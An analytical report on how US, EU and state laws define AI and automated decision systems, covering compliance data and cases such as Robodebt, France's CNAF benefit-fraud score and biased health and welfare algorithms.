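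OPM's advice covers software that scores or ranks applicants, which is presumed high-impact. OPM considers the presumption overcome if an official can trace each score to the agency's adopted scoring plan and the applicant's own answers, confirm that the score is correct and certify it. If nobody can trace the score, or if the official only repeats the software's reasons, the agency should treat the system as high-impact even if the official has formally signed off.

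Simple models meet these conditions more easily, because an official can check a table that awards five points for a relevant degree far more easily than a neural network's output. So although no system is too simple to be AI, an agency may find it easier to avoid the main duties if its system is simple. This is better than excluding simple systems from the definition, because the agency has to show that somebody can check the result.

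The written conditions are strict, but agencies buy screening software to spend less time reading applications. If 1,000 people applied for a job and a proper review of each file took ten minutes, reviewing them all would take about 167 hours, or more than four working weeks. The software would save that time only if officials relied on its output instead of reviewing every file themselves. OPM asks agencies to check accuracy through sampling, which would catch some errors but would not give every applicant an independent review.

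Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told FedScoop that a tool can have a "really significant impact" on an outcome without counting as high-impact. Anex-Ries welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that agencies could use AI to summarise and recommend candidates without the required safeguards. Under the EU Act, software that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if a recruiter can overrule it.

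The rules still need some limit, because a program that only checks whether an application includes a signature shouldn't need a full impact assessment. OPM's test would exempt it. Friedler has suggested asking whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all, which would be much easier to answer but might also require an assessment for the signature checker.

### What agencies report

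Federal agencies other than the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses every year. This is an advantage over the voluntary frameworks, which let an organisation keep its list private. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) told agencies to "err on the side of inclusion" when unsure, so an employee who doubts that an old regression model counts as AI should list it anyway.

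The latest combined inventory, for 2025, lists 3,611 AI use cases from 56 agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The article reports a 105% increase from 1,757 in 2024. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports a 70% increase, which implies a 2024 total of a little over 2,100. The two outlets apparently used different counts for 2024.

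Neither figure measures how much agencies' use of AI grew. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the increase came from changes in reporting, such as including research and development projects, and not from any major change in use. The total also includes projects still in development or testing, and about 9% of the entries are retired systems.

AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) counts 445 high-impact entries out of 3,611, or about 12%, plus another 110 that agencies presumed to be high-impact but then decided were not. In 2024, the equivalent categories made up roughly 16%. Including the 110 would raise the latest share to 15.4%, close to the 2024 share. The categories changed between the two years, so this doesn't prove that those decisions caused the fall.

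According to Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, many agencies justified these exceptions by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. She called the definition "extremely narrow". Around the April 2026 deadline, some agencies removed the high-impact label from systems they had already listed. It is unclear from the inventory alone whether they were correcting mistakes or trying to avoid the work that comes with the label.

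Agencies must report each waiver to OMB and publish a summary of it, or state that they have none. FedScoop's account of the inventory includes no government-wide total of waivers, so it is hard to say how often agencies use them.

Finding out what the inventories leave out is even harder. In *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the number of AI uses reported by 11 agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. But these numbers come from the agencies' own lists. To find missing systems, auditors would have to start from a list of all the software an agency runs and check which programs were fitted to data. NASA's extra 400 entries suggest that such a check could change the totals substantially.

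For 2025, some agencies published separate lists of the commercial AI they use, including chatbots and features built into Adobe programs and iPhones. A spam filter that came with an email service might appear on one of these lists, in the main inventory, or in neither.

### The same software in an agency and a company

| Example system | AI under M-25-21? | If a federal agency uses it | If a private firm uses it |
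|---|---|---|---|
| Neural feed ranker | Yes | High-impact if it is a principal basis for limiting the reach of protected speech | No duties |
| Logistic-regression scorecard | Yes | High-impact if it is a principal basis for a loan decision | No duties |
| Boosted-tree credit model | Yes | Same as the scorecard | No duties |
| Trained spam filter | Yes | Usually low-impact | No duties |
| Benefits formula | No | No duties | No duties |

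The last column covers only the executive actions, since private firms may have duties under other laws. The spam filter could be high-impact in unusual cases. For example, if an agency used one to screen public comments on a proposed regulation, the filter might block protected speech.

The Department of Agriculture and banks both lend money to farmers. If both used the same learned credit score to decide on a farmer's application, the memo would require only the department to test the score, assess its effects and offer an appeal where appropriate, though the farmer could lose the same loan either way. The requirements would apply even if the department bought the score from a private company, because the memo covers AI that agencies acquire.

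The memo also gives the farmer no right to enforce any of this. OMB states that the memo governs "only agencies' own use of AI" and creates no rights or obligations for the public. It does not cover rules that agencies make for other people's AI. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau must therefore follow the memo when it uses AI, but the memo does not require it to impose anything on the lenders it regulates.

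Credit scorecards, feed rankers and spam filters already count as AI, so a broader definition wouldn't by itself extend executive actions to the private companies that use them. A president can give orders to federal agencies, but generally needs a law from Congress to impose duties on private companies.

Before Trump revoked it, Executive Order 14110 used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require companies developing the most powerful models to report to the government. The order defined these models as having at least "tens of billions of parameters", far more than the 13 in a logistic regression with 12 inputs. The Biden administration set no minimum size for the AI that agencies use.

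## Do laws that define the decision instead of the technology work better?

These laws handle some cases better, but they shift the dispute from whether a tool is AI to how much it contributed to a decision. A law on automated decision systems covers a tool because of its role in a decision about a person, whatever technique it uses. A lender can't avoid such a law by arguing that logistic regression isn't AI, but it can argue that a loan officer made the decision and the score only helped. New York City has enforced a largely similar law since 2023, and few employers there have published the bias audits it requires for covered tools.

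### The case for leaving "AI" out of the definition

A good legal definition covers everything that needs regulating and nothing else. It should also be precise, easy to understand, practical to apply and flexible enough to cope with technical progress. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, compared existing definitions of AI with these six requirements and found that they clearly meet only the requirement of flexibility. Many cover game-playing programs, which hardly need regulating. Some define AI by success at reaching goals, so they leave out a self-driving car that can't reliably recognise pedestrians.

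Schuett quotes the computer scientist John McCarthy's description of the AI effect, "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more", but argues that it is about everyday usage. The effect doesn't make a written definition of AI less flexible, because the definition stays the same when people start using the word differently.

Schuett proposes that lawmakers start from the risk they want to reduce and define its causes, which may be how a system is made, what people use it for or what it can do. For example, a law could cover police use of facial recognition that relies on supervised learning, which means training on examples with known answers. In Schuett's view, the EU's 2021 proposal already worked this way, because its lists of techniques and high-risk uses determined what it covered and the term AI was an "empty shell". The EU later deleted the list of techniques, so more now depends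 on the definition itself, including the word "infers", which lenders still dispute.

Schuett's approach still leaves room for arguments about technique. The paper suggests that a recruiting system built on a simple statistical method carries less risk than one built on supervised learning. Logistic regression fits both descriptions, because it is a simple statistical method that learns from examples with known answers, so a lender and a regulator could have the same dispute again.

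*Defining and Demystifying Automated Decision Systems* (Richardson, 2022) avoids this by leaving technique out of the two definitions it proposes for laws on government software. The benefits formula meets both definitions. The narrow one covers systems that "use computation to aid or replace government decisions" affecting people's opportunities, access, liberties, rights or safety. The comprehensive one adds formulas and methods, and a long list of functions that includes ranking and calculating.

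This fits Krafft and colleagues' preference for definitions that describe what a system does. It also makes it easier to notice simple software, such as a spreadsheet, that few people looking for AI would check. Richardson gives the example of Idaho, where officials used a formula in an Excel spreadsheet to cut benefits under Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people with low incomes. The formula reduced benefits by 20% or 30% for 3,600 people with developmental and intellectual disabilities, and a court found the cuts unconstitutional.

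### How broad is too broad?

Richardson's comprehensive definition, taken literally, covers much of what a government does with computers. Richardson accepts that most modern government software uses algorithms or statistics and that regulating all of it would make no sense. Richardson would therefore have lawmakers use the comprehensive definition to order a study or an inventory, and the narrow one to ban a system or require audits. This is sensible, because listing a payroll program costs an agency very little, while an audit could be expensive.

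Richardson also allows exemptions, but bases them on how agencies use the software. Spam filters can be exempt because agencies don't use them to make decisions about the public, even though a faulty one might block an important message. Accounting software needs a closer look because, although most of it records payments, some helps officials choose which staff to lay off or which services to cut. Richardson warns that a blanket exemption would give developers a reason to design decision tools that qualify for it.

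Businesses raised the same objection about breadth when the California Privacy Protection Agency wrote rules on automated decisions. Its *FSOR Appendix B*, which summarises public comments and the agency's replies, records complaints that the rules would reach "common, decades-old, business tools" such as hiring platforms and inventory systems. Some businesses wanted the rules to cover only machine learning that makes final decisions.

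The agency replied that the duties it imposes apply only when a business uses a tool to make a significant decision about someone without human involvement. That is a good answer for inventory systems, which decide when to order more stock. But a hiring platform can decide who gets an interview, and a rejection affects the applicant the same way whether the software is old or new.

The agency also deleted the term "artificial intelligence" from its draft. One commenter feared that companies would claim their software was AI and therefore exempt, the reverse of what European lenders argue. The agency answered that the rules cover any technology that meets the test, including AI.

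Lawmakers could instead name the particular systems that worry them. Future of Privacy Forum's *Automated Decision-Making Systems* recommends this over a "one size fits all" definition, and New York City did it for hiring. But each law then covers only one subject, so someone refused a flat or a loan is not protected until another law covers housing or lending.

### Three laws and three tests of influence

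New York City's Local Law 144 applies to hiring and promotion. An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, and must publish the results and notify candidates. The law defines covered tools partly by technique. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Schulte Roth & Zabel, a tool must be "derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence". It must also produce a simple output, such as a score, that the employer uses to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making".

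New York City's enforcement agency then narrowed that last phrase. Its rules cover an employer that relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgment.

This leaves out a lot. For example, an employer might score candidates out of 100 on a software test, an interview and their experience, and weight the scores at 35%, 35% and 30%.

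| Candidate | Software test | Interview | Experience | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 60 | 70.5 |
| B | 50 | 70 | 70 | 63.0 |

The interviewers preferred B, who also has more experience, but the software's score puts A ahead. The tool still falls outside the law if the employer simply adds up the totals, because the test has the same weight as the interview, not more. Raising the test's weight to 36% and lowering the interview's to 34% would bring the tool under the law without changing who gets the job.

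California's rules apply to software that handles personal data and serves to "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking", whatever technique it uses (quoted in Faegre Drinker, 2025). A business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The duties begin on 1 January 2027 (California Privacy Protection Agency, *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy*, 2025).

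Colorado began with a law on AI and then dropped the term. Its 2024 act regulated "high-risk artificial intelligence systems" and was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators postponed it to 30 June, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The AI company xAI sued, and a federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly).

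The law that replaced the Colorado AI Act covers technology that processes personal data and produces output "used to make, guide, or assist a decision, judgment, or determination" about someone. Its duties apply when the output "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it.

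| | New York City | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Hiring and promotion | Lending, housing, education, work and health care | Similar areas, plus insurance and public benefits |
| How much the tool must matter | It is the only factor, outweighs each of the others or overrules them | It decides without human involvement | It is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome |
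| Main duties | Yearly bias audit and notice | Risk assessment, notice, opt-out and access to information | Notice, explanation of bad outcomes, correction of data and human review |

New York's law would not cover the software test in the example. California's rules would not cover it either if a qualified person properly reviewed each result, but Colorado's law would. That law places lighter duties on companies than the state once planned. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that it dropped impact assessments, and CFO Dive reports that it also removed every reference to algorithmic discrimination. Companies must offer human review only where this is "commercially reasonable". Richardson recommends roughly this combination of a broader definition and lighter duties, but had inventories in mind, not the rights of people refused a loan.

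### Can a token reviewer take a tool out of the rules?

California's test gives companies a reason to put a person into the process. Littler, a law firm that represents employers, suggests they consider adding adequate human review so that the rules don't apply. This is fine if the review is real, since the rules are meant partly to encourage careful review.

Critics told California's privacy agency that human review of automated decisions often isn't real. People tend to accept what software recommends even when they have evidence that it is wrong, a tendency researchers call automation bias. Some commenters wanted the rules to require that reviewers have enough time and resources. Others said that employers had used minimal human involvement to avoid New York City's Local Law 144 and would do the same in California.

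The agency replied that a reviewer who analyses an output must already spend the necessary time on it, and that a business can't "self-certify out of coverage" because using a covered tool without following the rules is illegal. This is legally correct, but a rejected applicant can't know how long anyone spent on the file. The Cigna doctors who allegedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim also had the authority to decide.

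Syrenis, a privacy software company, points out that an earlier draft of California's rules covered tools that merely "facilitated" human decisions. Restoring that word would cover many more tools, but organisations might still find ways to avoid the rules. Aspen Digital argues that they can escape even a bill covering software that "facilitates human decision making" by describing their processes as less automated than they are.

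California's employment discrimination rules use a broader test than its privacy rules. According to Akin, the discrimination rules have explicitly covered decisions made with automated systems since October 2025, including tools that only facilitate a decision. A program that ranks CVs for a recruiter can therefore fall under the discrimination rules but not the privacy rules. The broad wording of the discrimination rules adds little burden for employers, because discrimination was already illegal.

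### Spam filters, calculators and spreadsheets

All three laws list ordinary software that they exempt. The lists look alike, but the conditions attached to them differ.

| Law | Some of the software listed | What ends the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | "junk email filter, firewall, antivirus software, calculator, spreadsheet" | Supporting or replacing a discretionary decision, or materially affecting people |
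| California | "spellchecking, calculators, databases, and spreadsheets", and spam filters | Replacing human decision-making |
| Colorado, 2024 act | Calculators, spam filters, spreadsheets and others | Making a consequential decision or being a substantial factor in one |
| Colorado, 2026 act | The same three, among others | For spreadsheets, using machine learning or not needing human analysis; for calculators and spam filters, nothing |

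California's rules exempt a list of tools, including spreadsheets and calculators, on the condition that they don't make the decision. This exemption mostly reassures people, since a spreadsheet that decides nothing would fall outside the rules anyway. An early draft, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CPPA Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations*, gave an example of a use that the rules would still cover, in which a business uses spreadsheet formulas to determine which employees to dismiss. Some businesses later asked the agency to remove the condition, so that a decision made solely with a calculator would be exempt. The agency refused because companies could then use the listed tools to get around the rules.

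Colorado's new exemption for calculators and spam filters has no such condition, so it can change whether the law applies. A filter that hides an emailed job application from an employer is exempt even if the applicant loses the job because of it. The law also doesn't define "calculator", so a benefits office could argue that its formula is one because it only calculates a payment. A court would probably be sceptical, since almost any scoring software calculates something, but under the 2024 wording the argument would have made no difference.

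Colorado's law also excludes search, advertising, product recommendations, content moderation and activities related to fraud prevention from what it counts as consequential decisions. Loan applicants wrongly flagged as fraudsters may therefore miss out on its protections, as they do under the EU Act.

### The five systems under the three laws

| Example system | New York City | California | Colorado |
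|---|---|---|---|
| Neural feed ranker | No | No | No |
| Logistic-regression scorecard for loans | No, because it covers only hiring and promotion | Only if nobody properly reviews the result, and with large exemptions for financial data | Yes, if it materially influences the decision |
| Boosted-tree credit model for loans | Same as the scorecard | Same as the scorecard | Same as the scorecard |
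| Trained spam filter | No | No, unless it replaces a human decision | No |
| Benefits formula | No | No, because the rules cover businesses | Unclear |

Every one of these laws treats the two credit models the same way, which is the clearest advantage of this approach. Nobody has to establish whether a decision tree chose the scorecard's bins or whether fitting a weight counts as inference. An applicant denied a loan has the same rights whichever model led to the denial.

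Colorado's law also avoids the EU's trouble with older systems. It applies to consequential decisions made on or after its starting date, so it covers a lender's twenty-year-old scorecard from the first decision of 2027. Nobody has to work out whether retraining changed the model's "design". A developer that sells a model must tell the lenders using it about any update likely to affect its results, which can include a change to the model's weights.

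It is unclear whether Colorado's law covers the benefits formula, partly because of the word "calculator" and partly because the law may not apply to state agencies. It lists public benefits among the areas it covers, but it places its duties on a "person doing business in Colorado".

None of the three laws covers feed rankers. A feed makes thousands of small choices about what someone sees, and none of them resembles refusing a loan. The worry that training might reward a ranker for changing its users is about the combined effect of these choices over months, so a law built around single decisions isn't well suited to it.

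### What New York's employers disclosed

The bias audits under Local Law 144 compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

If a tool passes 100 of 400 men (25%) and 60 of 300 women (20%), the ratio for women is 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.8. In American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool.

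For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. The investigators found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%). *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites earlier research that found only 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

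These figures don't show that about 95% of the employers broke the law. An employer with no published audit could be in any of three positions, and outsiders can't tell which.

| The employer's position | Is it breaking the law? | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| It has no software that scores or ranks candidates | No | A full list of its hiring software |
| It has such software but has decided that the law doesn't cover it | Only if it is wrong | Records of how recruiters use and weigh the scores |
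| It knows that the law covers its software but hasn't published an audit | Yes | The same records, and internal legal advice |

The researchers call this situation "null compliance", because an investigator who finds nothing can't tell whether an employer has complied. They blame the discretion the law gives employers. In the invented hiring example, an outsider would need to know whether the test's weight was 35% or 36%, and a recruiter who looks at everything together may not use fixed weights at all.

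Employers' discretion may also have skewed the published audits toward favorable results. Nearly all the audits the students found reported impact ratios above 0.8. Most hiring tools may select people that evenly, but an employer with a ratio of 0.6 also has a good reason to reconsider whether the law covers its tool and requires it to publish an audit.

In December 2025 New York State's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. His auditors examined 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the city's enforcement agency had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the agency handled complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*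 (2026).

The auditors found only potential violations, since they hadn't proved that each company used a covered tool. The 32 companies also can't be taken to represent all the city's employers. But the gap between one and 17 shows that weak checking, as well as real non-use, could explain some of the silence in the earlier study. According to the comptroller's statement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) republished, the agency had trouble spotting violations when employers didn't disclose that they used AI or didn't post audits. Applicants can't make up for this by complaining if they don't know that software screened them.

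The city has agreed to adopt most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) also requires a study of how these tools affect employees. Under both measures, the employer still decides first whether its own tool is covered.

### California's list with nothing on it

Public agencies have the same problem. A 2023 California law, AB 302, requires the state's Department of Technology to list the high-risk automated decision systems that state agencies use or plan to use. Its broad definition covers tools that "assist or replace" human decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, in areas such as employment, credit and criminal justice. The department asked nearly 200 state bodies and reported in 2025 that none had any such systems.

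The news organisation CalMatters quickly found tools that seemed to belong on the list. California's prison system gives inmates scores that estimate how likely they are to reoffend. The state's unemployment office had used software that scored claims for possible fraud and, at the end of 2020, stopped payments on 1.1 million claims. About 600,000 of them later turned out to be legitimate.

Some of the omissions may be correct. The fraud scoring dates from 2020, and an agency that had since stopped using it would be right to leave it out. But the prison system still used the reoffending scores. Officials might argue that these scores only help them choose rehabilitation programmes and so have no legal or similarly significant effect, but they would then be leaving out a tool in use because of how they read the definition. The report doesn't say how many agencies had no tools and how many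 had tools they judged too minor to count.

California's AB 302 uses the broad verb "assist" that critics of the privacy rules wanted, but the agencies still reported nothing. This suggests that narrow wording doesn't fully explain New York's low numbers. Instructions also seem to matter, since US federal agencies were told to include doubtful cases and listed more than 3,600 uses of AI for 2025.

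New York City also relies on self-reporting for its own software, with agencies reporting which AI tools they use, according to a 2026 state audit covered in Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). A city spokesman replied that the city's March report had listed a record number of algorithmic tools, but the increase could equally reflect better reporting or more tools.

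A regulator could distinguish organisations that don't use covered programs from those that use them but exempt themselves. It would first require each organisation to list every program that produces a score, ranking or recommendation about a person, whether or not the organisation thinks the law covers it. The regulator would then check how staff use the results from a sample of these programs and decide for itself which ones are covered. This would cost more than waiting for organisations to come forward, but it would give a meaningful estimate of how many programs the law covers.

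### When a broad definition removes protections

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill, by 215 votes to 214, that would have stopped states and cities from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The ban covered laws regulating AI models, AI systems and "automated decision systems". The bill defined automated decision systems, in nearly the same words as Local Law 144, as processes derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI whose simple outputs "materially influence or replace human decision making".

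Advocates of regulation had spent years promoting such definitions because they cover credit scorecards and other software that people may not call AI. This bill used one in a ban that would have stopped states from protecting people against that same software. Local Law 144 and Colorado's 2024 act were obvious targets, and California's draft privacy rules would probably have been another. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the ban, so it never became law.

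The bill also shows that whether companies want to be covered by a definition of AI depends on what the law does to those it covers. European lenders want regression left out of the definition because the EU Act imposes duties on AI systems. Under a ban on state AI laws, an American lender would have wanted its scorecard to count as AI, since that would have freed it from state rules. The House bill also covered automated decision systems, so lenders would not have had to argue that a scorecard is AI.

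An exception covered requirements under general laws that treat AI and comparable non-AI systems the same way. A state ban on lending discrimination that applied equally to loan officers and scorecards would therefore have had a good chance of surviving, as would a rule that every lender must explain a refusal, however it reached the decision. A similar rule that applied only to automated decisions would have been much easier to strike down.

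## Are simple or long-used systems less harmful?

Simple or long-used systems are not reliably less harmful. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which did little more than spread people's annual incomes evenly over the year, hurt hundreds of thousands of people. In most well-known cases, the harm came mainly from what officials chose to calculate and how hard it was for people to object. Outsiders can find faults sooner in simple models, but someone still has to fix them.

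The answer matters for definitions because lower risk was one of the reasons governments gave for leaving regression out of the AI Act.

### Robodebt

Robodebt ran from 2015 to 2019 and used no machine learning. According to the legal magazine LSJ, its software compared people's annual income in tax records with the welfare department's figures. It averaged the annual income over the year, and the government then demanded money back from people whose benefits looked too high for their average income.

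Averaging goes wrong when earnings vary, because Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. For example, an invented rule might pay A$500 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200. A student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops working and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, with a right to the full A$500 each time. Averaging gives an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, which would reduce the benefit to 500 − 0.5 × 800 = A$100. The software calculates a debt of 13 × 400 = A$5,200, although the student owes nothing.

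Peter Whiteford wrote an expert report on income averaging for the Royal Commission, the public inquiry into robodebt. In *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, published in The Conversation, he explains that averaging was especially unsuitable for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

The scheme raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, according to *Accountability and justice*. That is an average of about A$4,000 per person. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors.

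The Royal Commission reported in 2023 that Robodebt produced inaccurate results and did not follow the income rules in the Social Security Act, according to *Robodebt Royal Commision* (2024), an overview from APRA, Australia's financial regulator. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese quoted the commission's verdict that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". In June 2026 a court approved a further settlement that will split A$475 million among about 125,000 people. According to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026), the scheme has now cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, which is more than all the debts it raised. Some of the people affected went without food or died by suicide.

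People could see the mistake without understanding a complicated model. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says that tribunals ruled against averaging in numerous cases while the scheme was running. The government kept using it anyway. Recipients effectively had to prove that they didn't owe the money, so someone who no longer had payslips from several years earlier could lose even when the calculation was plainly wrong. Automation made the bad calculation cheap enough to repeat hundreds of thousands of times.

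### France's family-benefit score

CNAF, the French family-benefit fund, uses logistic regression to help choose which households to check for overpayments. Every month its software analyses data on more than 32 million people and calculates over 13 million scores, according to *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) by La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group that is suing to stop the scoring.

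CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) describes a new version, in use since January 2026. The fund fitted it to the records of 12,000 households that staff had chosen at random and audited. It estimates the risk that a household has been overpaid by at least €600 over at least six months, which was true of 18% of the sample. Staff removed inputs such as sex, address and nationality, then chose among the rest mainly by using statistical tests.

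The fund has also published the model's odds ratios, which show how much each fact multiplies the odds of a large overpayment. In the part of the model that covers periods before France began pre-filling income declarations, having a partner without a job multiplies the odds by 1.3, total benefits of €200 to €1,400 a month by 1.5, and an in-work benefit of more than €250 a month by 2.7. Together, these three facts multiply the odds by about 5.3. If a household with none of them had a 5% risk, an otherwise similar household with all three would have a risk of about 22%.

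The random audits are a strength, because a model fitted only to households that inspectors already suspected could have reproduced the inspectors' prejudices. But the scores still differ greatly between types of household, as figures for lone-parent families in CNAF's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d'un groupe de travail du comité d'éthique* (2025) show.

| Group of households | Share who are lone-parent families |
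|---|---|
| All households receiving benefits | About 16% (implied by the other figures) |
| Households with a large, long overpayment | 27% |
| Top 5% of scores, previous model | 43% |
| Top 1% of scores, previous model | 49% |

Overpayments of this kind affect 31% of lone-parent families, against 18% of all households. But lone-parent families make up a much larger share of the highest scores than of the overpayments. This comes from ranking people by risk and starting at the top of the list, and a neural network could easily have the same effect. The ethics committee's working group noted that checking more households would spread the checks more evenly. The fund could also choose households at random, but it would find fewer overpayments per check.

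These figures measure who is likely to be checked, but not who wrongly lost money. A check can be intrusive, and about a third of the 166,000 checks prompted by the score in 2024 took place on site. Checks can also help recipients, who were owed a quarter of the money that all of CNAF's checks corrected that year.

Fifteen organisations took the case to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, in October 2024, and ten more had joined by January 2026. France's rights ombudsman has told the court that the scoring is discriminatory. CNAF answers that it has to use people's economic situation because many benefits depend on income, and that having few inspectors justifies better targeting. The groups expected a public hearing in spring 2026.

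*Mémoire en observations* (2026), by the claimants' lawyer Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, cites an internal CNAF study of the old and new models. In both, households with a member from outside the EU were over-represented in the top 5% of scores, even though the new model doesn't use nationality. This can happen when income, benefits or other facts the model uses differ between nationalities. CNAF disputes that the study is reliable evidence of discrimination.

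Six years of use were a reason to check the previous version of the score again rather than trust it more. CNAF built it on data from October 2015 to March 2017 and used it from late 2019 until the new version replaced it. In that time France reformed two of the benefits the score covered, and the model reflected neither reform. CNAF doesn't say how much accuracy the model lost.

CNAF does not seem to regard the score as AI. Its new rules for managing data and algorithms already cover the score, and it writes that they may eventually extend to projects that use artificial intelligence.

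### A good prediction of the wrong thing

A model can predict its target accurately and still do harm because the target is wrong. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines software that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The developer fitted it to predict the cost of each patient's treatment, as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. But hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care.

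The researchers compared patients' scores with their actual health and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Removing this gap would have raised the Black share of patients automatically selected for the programme from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers then trained new models on the same patients, changing only the target. Black patients made up 14.1% of those in the top 3% of scores when the models predicted cost, compared with 26.7% when they predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The technique hardly mattered, because a more powerful model would only have predicted the wrong target more accurately. The developer and the researchers then worked on a version that combined cost with health, which reduced the bias by 84%.

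### Flagged without a reason

The Dutch childcare-benefit scandal is a stronger case against a learned model, although the model was only part of it. From 2013 the tax authority used a risk model trained on earlier applications marked correct or incorrect. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Staff reviewed the highest-scoring applications but got no explanation for the scores.

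The Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority had handled nationality data in unlawful and discriminatory ways, and fined it €2.75 million in 2021. Officials had also demanded that parents repay a whole year's benefit over small errors, which drove families into debt. This practice came from how officials and courts read the law, not from the model. The tax authority targeted other victims by investigating entire childcare agencies, so it is hard to say how much of the damage began with the model's scores. The scandal affected tens of thousands of parents, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

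Amsterdam tried to avoid a repeat by building a model that people could read. Its Smart Check software used 15 facts about each welfare applicant to decide which applications needed closer review. The model was an explainable boosting machine, a form of boosted trees that lets staff see how each fact changes the score. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, describes the results.

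The first version wrongly flagged migrants more often than other applicants. The developers corrected this by giving some training cases more weight, and in 2023 the city tried the software on about 1,600 real applications. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications with problems. The city dropped the project. The model was readable, but nobody could predict this unfairness from reading it, and only the trial revealed it.

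### What simple and established models do better

These cases are famous because they went wrong, so they can't show how often simple systems fail. Thousands of regression models may work well without anyone writing about them. Some evidence also supports treating simple models differently.

Readable models are easier to challenge. CNAF published the code of its new score on 15 January 2026. Fifteen days later, Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh gave the court a list of the inputs that raise the score, with the odds ratio for each and the kind of discrimination it allegedly involves. No such list would exist for a neural network with millions of weights. Publication can also help the organisation being criticised. La Quadrature du Net writes that receiving disability benefits raises a person's score, but CNAF reports that the new model doesn't use them.

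But a model is only this easy to challenge if outsiders can see it. CNAF had long refused to publish the code of the score it was using. When the lawyer wrote to the court, CNAF had still not answered a request for the previous version, which was in use when the case began.

Long use can also produce evidence that laboratory tests don't. CNAF knows, for example, that inspectors left 37% of the households scoring 0.9 or more unchecked for a year, though they checked nearly all of the top 1%. It plans to compare the new model's results with those of two simpler methods, choosing households at random and choosing those that receive the most money.

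Such records can mislead if they cover only the people the model selected. A lender learns whether its approved borrowers repay but not whether the people it refused would have. After twenty years, its scorecard might look excellent even if it had turned away thousands of reliable borrowers. CNAF avoids this problem by auditing 6,000 random households every year. How long a system has been used matters less than whether anyone collects results for people it would have passed over.

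More flexible models can also create risks that simple ones don't. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compares logistic regression with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, using nearly 10 million US mortgages. The random forest predicted default more accurately, but Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to benefit from switching to it.

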